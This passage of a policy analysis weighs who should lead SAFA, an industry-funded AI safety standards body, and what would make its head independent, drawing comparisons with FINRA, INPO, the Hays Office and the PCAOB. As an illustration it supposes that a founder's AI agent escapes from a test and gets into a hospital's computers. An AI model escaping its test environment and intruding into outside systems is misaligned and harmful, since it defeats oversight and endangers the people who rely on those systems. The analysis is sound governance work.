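Some Democratic distrust would come from the AI industry's political spending rather than from anything about Krishnan or Prabhakar. In 2025 the political fund Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for a House seat in New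 York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz before the fund launched, and there is no sign that he was involved in it. Still, Democrats who had faced the fund's advertisements would recognise the name of his old firm. They would also recognise the name of OpenAI, which would remain a founder of SAFA whoever led it.

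### Krishnan and a Democratic House

Suppose Krishnan is running SAFA in March 2027 when a founder's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a hospital's computers. He can call Michael, who may well have heard already. A House committee then asks for SAFA's report on the incident.

If Krishnan hands over what the committee wants, the founders may be less candid with him next time. If he refuses, he looks like a Trump ally protecting companies from Congress, and the committee can issue a subpoena. This worry is realistic because members of both parties were already attacking Nvidia's Jensen Huang at hearings in early December over allegations that chips had been diverted to China. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas once the Democrats take over.

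The Democrats would probably quote Krishnan's "FDA" remark back to him and cite SAFA as proof that voluntary rules are not enough. He would have one good answer, to agree with them. A former Trump adviser who said his own organisation needed a law behind it might win over Republicans, and possibly the president, whom Prabhakar could not persuade. Nothing in his record suggests he would do this, but a bad enough incident could change his mind.

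The Democratic majority would also help him warn the companies credibly that something worse would follow if SAFA failed. He could not do that in September. By March he could point to three bills, though the companies would know that Trump might veto them.

### Prabhakar and the Trump White House

If Prabhakar led SAFA during the same incident, the company would tell Michael within hours, because he can hurt it, and tell SAFA later. The Force's leaders would not need to return her calls, since they already deal with the companies directly.

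They might not want to, either. Prabhakar has opposed Trump's policies in court and in the press, which is much more provocative than having once worked for Anthropic. She may still know people at NIST, but CAISI's staff have begun reporting informally to the White House, so helping her could be risky for them.

Congress would receive Prabhakar better. A Democratic chairman could ask her to testify about the incident and then ask whether SAFA is enough. Judging by her 2025 essay, her honest answer would be no. That answer might please Anthropic, whose chief executive called for a government agency in July, but it might not please the other founders, especially if they had hired her partly to persuade Democrats that a private body was enough.

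Which start would be worse depends on how long the founders expect to need SAFA. In 2027, being shut out by the Force would probably hurt more than a hostile hearing, because the White House can set deadlines a few weeks ahead, as it did in December, while Congress may take years to pass a law. But a standards body needs to outlast a president. If the founders choose Krishnan for his access, they will lose that advantage when Trump leaves office in January 2029, about two years after SAFA opens.

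### How states, allies and other companies might see it

State officials have reason to be wary of SAFA whoever leads it. In June OpenAI proposed writing state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and then preventing states from regulating frontier AI themselves (summarised in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). States might suspect that SAFA's standards are meant to replace their own. Appointing Krishnan, who supported the executive order challenging state laws, would increase that suspicion, while appointing Prabhakar, who opposed that policy, would ease it.

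The states are also in a stronger position than they were in June, now that the main federal proposals would not override stronger state laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Whoever leads SAFA may have to fit its standards around California's.

Foreign governments would probably like Prabhakar better but learn less from her. On 22 September, two days before the candidates' names came out, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. Krishnan had told the Europeans earlier in the year to worry less about governance, so many of them would see SAFA under him as a way to promote American companies. They might deal with him anyway, because he could tell them what Washington would accept. Whoever led SAFA, an ally considering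 whether to accept its test results in place of the ally's own would want to see the tests.

Krishnan has better connections than Prabhakar to the companies outside SAFA that signed Trump's accord. He has worked at Meta and with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which are also outside SAFA, declined to sign, but both had joined the voluntary commitments that Prabhakar promoted in 2023, so she might find it easier to recruit them. However, their reasons for staying out of the accord may have nothing to do with party politics, and Krishnan has worked with Microsoft on early access to its models.

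Smaller competitors, such as Cohere, object mainly to their rivals writing the rules, and choosing a leader from either candidate's party wouldn't address that. Meta could turn down either candidate, because if it keeps to the White House's timetable, it will have its own outside auditor and internal standards by the end of January without needing SAFA.

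## What makes the head of an industry-funded regulator independent

The head of SAFA is independent if he or she can decide against the companies that fund it without losing the job, the budget or the information the work requires. A leader whom both parties liked could still be unable to rule against Google. Courage helps, but nobody can measure it in advance. The terms of the post are easier to check: who appoints the head, who can dismiss him or her and on what grounds, who sets the budget, what information the head can demand, which investments and later jobs the rules forbid, and who supervises SAFA.

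FINRA is the obvious comparison because it has published by-laws, operates under a federal statute (the Securities Exchange Act of 1934) and has a long record that people can criticise.

### Appointment and dismissal

FINRA's board hires the chief executive and can dismiss him or her, so the chief executive's independence depends heavily on who sits on the board. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 members, made up of the chief executive, ten industry governors and 11 to 14 public governors. Governors serve three-year terms and generally cannot serve more than two in a row.

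The brokers who pay for FINRA therefore cannot dismiss its head alone, though they have plenty of influence. The board's chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*). Public governors can have conflicts too. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, mention a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

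FINRA now wants to end the public majority on its board. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a board of 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. A 13-member board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. The industry could also hold majorities on the committees for nominations, finance and regulatory policy, though not on the audit committee.

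Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) traces the present arrangement to 1996, when the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had policed the Nasdaq stock market poorly and had let the market's dealers unduly influence its work. One of the 14 undertakings the SEC imposed on NASD required substantial public representation. FINRA argues that this conflict disappeared when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff, not governors, decide enforcement cases. Both points are fair, but the firms on the board still pay for FINRA and answer to it. If the SEC agrees to the change, SAFA's founders could cite FINRA as a precedent for a board that the industry controls.

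The Exchange Act also protects independence by letting the SEC, after a hearing, remove an officer or governor of a self-regulatory organisation who has failed, without reasonable excuse, to enforce its rules. FINRA's head therefore has reason to fear being too lenient as well as too strict, while SAFA's head would have reason to fear only the companies.

In July, Hassabis spoke of a board with an independent majority, but no account of SAFA since then has included one. Nor has anyone reported how long the head would serve or the grounds for dismissal.

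### Money

FINRA's board approves its major financial decisions. In a report on the board's March meeting, FINRA (2026) explains that it accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it can use them. Otherwise the head could balance the budget by imposing more fines. The operating budget comes mostly from fees on more than 3,000 firms. Federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that resents a fine can't stop paying fees without leaving the business.

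SAFA would start with three founding companies. If they shared the costs equally, one offended company could remove a third of the budget by leaving. It could also apply pressure without leaving, by paying late or questioning the size of the testing team at budget time.

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares the problem to credit ratings, where the companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. That arrangement badly damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is imperfect, because bond issuers could shop around for a more lenient agency and SAFA would have no rival at first. But SAFA would have only three customers, far fewer than a rating agency had, so each would have more power over it.

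The article proposes letting the laboratories pay for shared testing infrastructure but not for the writing of safety specifications. An easier remedy is to collect several years' money in advance. Facebook paid this way in 2019, when it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust made it hard for Facebook to cut off the board's funding, but the company still decided which kinds of case the board could hear.

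### Information

FINRA can order a member firm or its staff to hand over records and testify, and can bar people from the industry if they refuse. SAFA has no reported right to demand anything. Companies now decide for each release whether to give evaluators access to frontier models, and they do so under confidentiality agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. If SAFA worked on those terms, its head could judge only what the companies chose to show.

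Governments have the same difficulty. British regulation lacks statutory powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop dangerous systems, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). California is further ahead. Its SB 53 lets government bodies verify what companies say about their risks, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. The law also requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. Unless SAFA's contracts set a shorter deadline, its head might learn of an incident after a state official does.

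A contract could do most of what FINRA's rule does. It would have to cover models a company uses only internally and logs of an AI agent's actions before and after an incident, because a company under suspicion has the most reason to withhold those.

### Investments and later jobs

FINRA restricts what its staff can own, and its rules bar a former officer from representing anyone in a FINRA disciplinary case for one year. The rule on later work is not very strict, because a departing chief executive could join a large brokerage the next day and have a colleague handle any disciplinary cases.

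Later jobs are the harder problem, because a person who hopes to work for a company has nothing to disclose yet. Nobody has reported any conflict-of-interest rules for SAFA, but it needs them because of Krishnan's fund and Barnes's and Christiano's current jobs.

A recent British case suggests that informal arrangements for handling conflicts of interest can fail badly. Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a government agency that funds research. According to Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, the safeguards meant to make this acceptable had been in place for five days when he quit the agency, and members of Parliament wanted to know how anyone had cleared the conflict. SAFA's head would have much more influence over Anthropic than the chair of a research funder has. A two-year ban on working for any member company after leaving SAFA, with some pay during the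 ban, would be a sensible minimum.

### Supervision

The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from people whom FINRA has punished. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because of this oversight, and that SAFA is unlikely to get an equivalent. But the SEC is less independent than it was when FINRA began. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. The SEC's *Commission Quorum Requirement*, a rule change this autumn, also lets a single commissioner decide a matter when conflicts of interest disqualify all the others.

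A federal supervisor would therefore protect SAFA's head from the companies but expose him or her to the president. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this exposure is a reason to prefer a private body.

Critics still complain that FINRA is lax, despite the supervision it is under. FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, but 103 of them were against small firms, 27% more than the year before, according to The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* (2026). Some small firms conclude that FINRA picks on members who cannot afford to fight. The figures are weak evidence for that, because most FINRA members are small firms by a wide margin and the totals do not show what anyone had done wrong.

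| Condition | FINRA | SAFA in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Board with a public majority, which FINRA wants to end | The founders' working group is discussing names; who decides is unknown |
| Dismissal | The board; also the SEC, for failing to enforce the rules | Nothing reported |
| Budget | Fees from more than 3,000 firms that must belong; fines kept separate | Industry money; no terms reported |
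| Information | Can demand records and testimony | No reported right to demand any |
| Investments and later jobs | Limits on holdings; one-year bar on appearing in disciplinary cases | Nothing reported |
| Supervision | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None planned |

### Four first leaders

A leader's determination or weakness might matter more than whether the terms are good or bad. Several earlier bodies hired a well-known first leader, so we can look at what happened next.

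Will Hays is the closest precedent for hiring a party insider. He had chaired the Republican National Committee and was President Harding's postmaster general when the film studios hired him in 1922 to run their new trade association for about $100,000 a year. Hollywood had just had several scandals, and many states were considering censorship. Hays was good at the political part of the job. That November, he campaigned against a censorship law in Massachusetts, and voters rejected it by more than two to one.

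He had much less success controlling the films. His association issued a list of things to avoid in 1927 and adopted a full Production Code in 1930, but a studio that disliked a ruling could appeal to a panel of producers from other studios, who might soon want the same favor. In 1934, after Catholic groups organized boycotts, the studios set up a proper enforcement office under Joseph Breen. A member that released a film without Breen's certificate faced a $25,000 fine, and the big studios would not show it in their theaters. Appeals now went to the association's board in New York. Most studios obeyed for about two decades.

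Hays ran the association from 1922 to 1945, so a change of leader cannot explain why enforcement suddenly worked in 1934. The boycotts and the new powers explain it better. Enforcement weakened after 1948, when the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in an antitrust case and they had to sell their theaters. Strict enforcement also meant enforcing bad rules, such as the ban on showing romance between black and white characters.

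After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a technical choice. He was a retired vice admiral who had been the first commander of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, and he led INPO until 1984. The average American reactor shut down automatically several times a year around 1980, and less than once a year by the late 1990s. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, since federal regulators tightened their rules and operators gained experience over the same period.

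INPO, which looks like the best precedent for SAFA because it had no legal powers, relied on outside pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, and the utilities' mutual insurer required INPO membership. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The commission shut the plant down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, and it was only after this that a scathing letter from Wilkinson's successor helped to force out the utility's top executives.

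Wilkinson probably deserves more personal credit than Hays. Engineers who had to open their control rooms to inspectors could hardly say he didn't understand reactors, and he set the early standards when he had little to copy. But utilities mostly did not compete for the same customers, so admitting a fault to one another did them little harm, whereas an AI company that admits a fault to SAFA may be helping a rival.

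Mary Schapiro, FINRA's first chief executive, had both regulatory experience and regulatory powers. She had been an SEC commissioner, had chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and was running NASD when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA in July 2007. FINRA took over a full rulebook and members that could not leave. Schapiro left in January 2009 to chair the SEC.

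Two large frauds came to light around the end of Schapiro's tenure. FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's largely because he ran it through an advisory business over which FINRA had no authority, though his brokerage was a member. No chief executive could have sent examiners there. Allen Stanford's firm sold fraudulent certificates of deposit, and a committee of FINRA's board later found that staff had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, when the regulator was still NASD and Schapiro oversaw its regulatory work. The staff did too little with those warnings. SAFA could have both problems, since its threshold would place many models outside its authority and its staff would be new.

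William Webster, by contrast, led a body that Congress had created, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. On 25 October 2002 the SEC voted 3–2 to make him the board's first chairman. He was a former judge who had headed both the FBI and the CIA, and he was highly regarded in Washington. Within days, newspapers reported that he had led the audit committee of U.S. Technologies, a company facing accusations of fraud, and that the committee had dismissed its outside auditors after they raised concerns. Webster had told the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, but Pitt had not told the other commissioners. Pitt resigned on 5 November, and Webster announced his own resignation a week later.

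The board survived because its powers did not depend on him. The law gave it compulsory funding and the right to inspect accounting firms. William McDonough, who had run the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, took over in June 2003. A similar scandal could end SAFA, since its members could leave while the companies looked for a new head. It would therefore be wise to publish the first head's ties before the appointment, even if everyone involved thinks they are harmless.

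### An insider with a term and a neutral without one

Suppose SAFA could hire either of two people. The first, an insider, has worked for one party for thirty years. The insider would have a five-year contract, and SAFA's budget would be fixed for the same period. Only directors with no ties to the founders could dismiss the insider, and only for misconduct or incapacity. The second, a neutral, is a scientist everyone respects, but the founders could dismiss the neutral with a month's notice.

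If a founder's unreleased model fails a test for hacking ability two weeks before its launch and the founder calls the test flawed, the neutral head can probably stand firm. Dismissing a famous scientist over a failed safety test would be front-page news, and the founders would know it.

Most disputes would be more routine than that. The head would have to decide whether a test needs another attempt, whether an incident was serious enough to report, and which of two benchmarks counts. If the head gave way on one of these to keep a founder happy, the press would not notice, and there could be a respectable reason for doing so, since SAFA will be no use to anyone if its funders leave. But fifty such concessions could make the standards much weaker without causing a scandal.

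The insider could refuse all fifty requests and keep the job, but might not want to. If the White House wanted the model released quickly, someone hoping for a cabinet post might accept the founder's criticism of the test too readily. A fixed term protects its holder from the companies but does little about ambition. It also means SAFA would have to keep a lazy or biased insider until the five years ended.

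The neutral candidate would probably do better in the first year, when reporters would watch almost every decision. The insider's contract terms would matter more in every later year, and a successor could inherit them. The founders could get both advantages by offering the neutral candidate the insider's contract.

SAFA could even give its chief executive more security than Congress could. The law that created the audit board originally let the SEC dismiss its members only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and in 2021 the SEC removed the board's chairman, William Duhnke. The limits on protecting officials from dismissal do not apply to a private company. But a court would usually award a wrongly dismissed chief executive money rather than the job, so SAFA's by-laws would have to take the power of dismissal away from the founders altogether.

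Even good by-laws can fail in a serious dispute. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and within five days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. Gadinis cites the episode as proof that structure alone is not enough and that someone outside has to inspect what a company does. The episode also shows that SAFA's head would need support from people the companies depend on, such as their researchers and largest customers.

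### The case against self-regulation, and the replies

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg also criticised the laboratories' self-policing at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. Clegg ran Meta's global affairs for several years while the company funded the Oversight Board, so he knows how much work it takes to make a company-funded body credible.

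Austin has the broadest objection. She thinks that any system for governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable, and that SAFA is no more democratic than the federal improvisation it responds to. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The poll shows demand for standards, but not who people think should write them, and many respondents might accept a truly independent private body. But even a perfectly independent head of SAFA would be unelected, and better by-laws would not answer that objection.

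The practical argument for SAFA is that without it there would be no common standard at all this winter. Gadinis adds that regulation tends to follow what companies have already built, and that the European Union's AI Act copied the companies' own regime almost intact. This is too strong, because the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before any of SAFA's three founders had published a framework for frontier safety. But the Act's later rules for general-purpose models do resemble the laboratories' own practices, so a decent private standard could well become the basis for a law.

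His main example is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write international standards, and it operated like a club for a quarter of a century. A board replaced it in 2001. The board's members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators later gained a veto, but only over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

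This is probably the best design available for SAFA, and it answers the objection that an industry's money always corrupts its standards. But by Gadinis's own account, the club reformed because the SEC refused to recognise its rules until it did. Governments then made companies follow the standards, and securities regulators enforced them. The example supports a private body that faces demands from a government, and SAFA does not yet face any.

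Google DeepMind and Anthropic make a different argument, that industry practices can keep up with a fast-moving technology and prevent a race to the bottom on safety. Prabhakar made a similar point about market pressure in 2023, and it is plausible. But SAFA would have no government oversight, whereas *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that the practices the two companies defended were to develop alongside it.

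李 reports from within the industry a fear that SAFA will shut out developers of open models. That fear is harder to assess. The founders can reply that they would bear the early costs themselves, but a developer who is exempt at first may later have to meet standards that others wrote. FINRA reserves three industry seats for small firms, and SAFA could do the same for open-model developers, though three votes would not protect them from a hostile majority.

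Some rules that hurt open developers might also be justified. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and the House of Commons committee, which has no product to sell, wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A strict test for open models could be an honest precaution or a way to hold back a competitor, and its wording might be the same either way. The head would have to publish the evidence for the test and be free to reject the test if that evidence was poor.

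Antitrust law gives excluded developers another defense. Courts have sometimes protected FINRA's rules from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises them, but SAFA would have no such supervisor. Austin notes that the White House accord appears to approve of regular meetings between the companies about safety standards, but that the administration could still threaten enforcement against coordination it disliked. That threat could discourage the founders from writing rules to exclude a rival, but it could equally discourage them from agreeing to slow down when a test goes badly. SAFA's head would have no power to protect them from enforcement over such an agreement.
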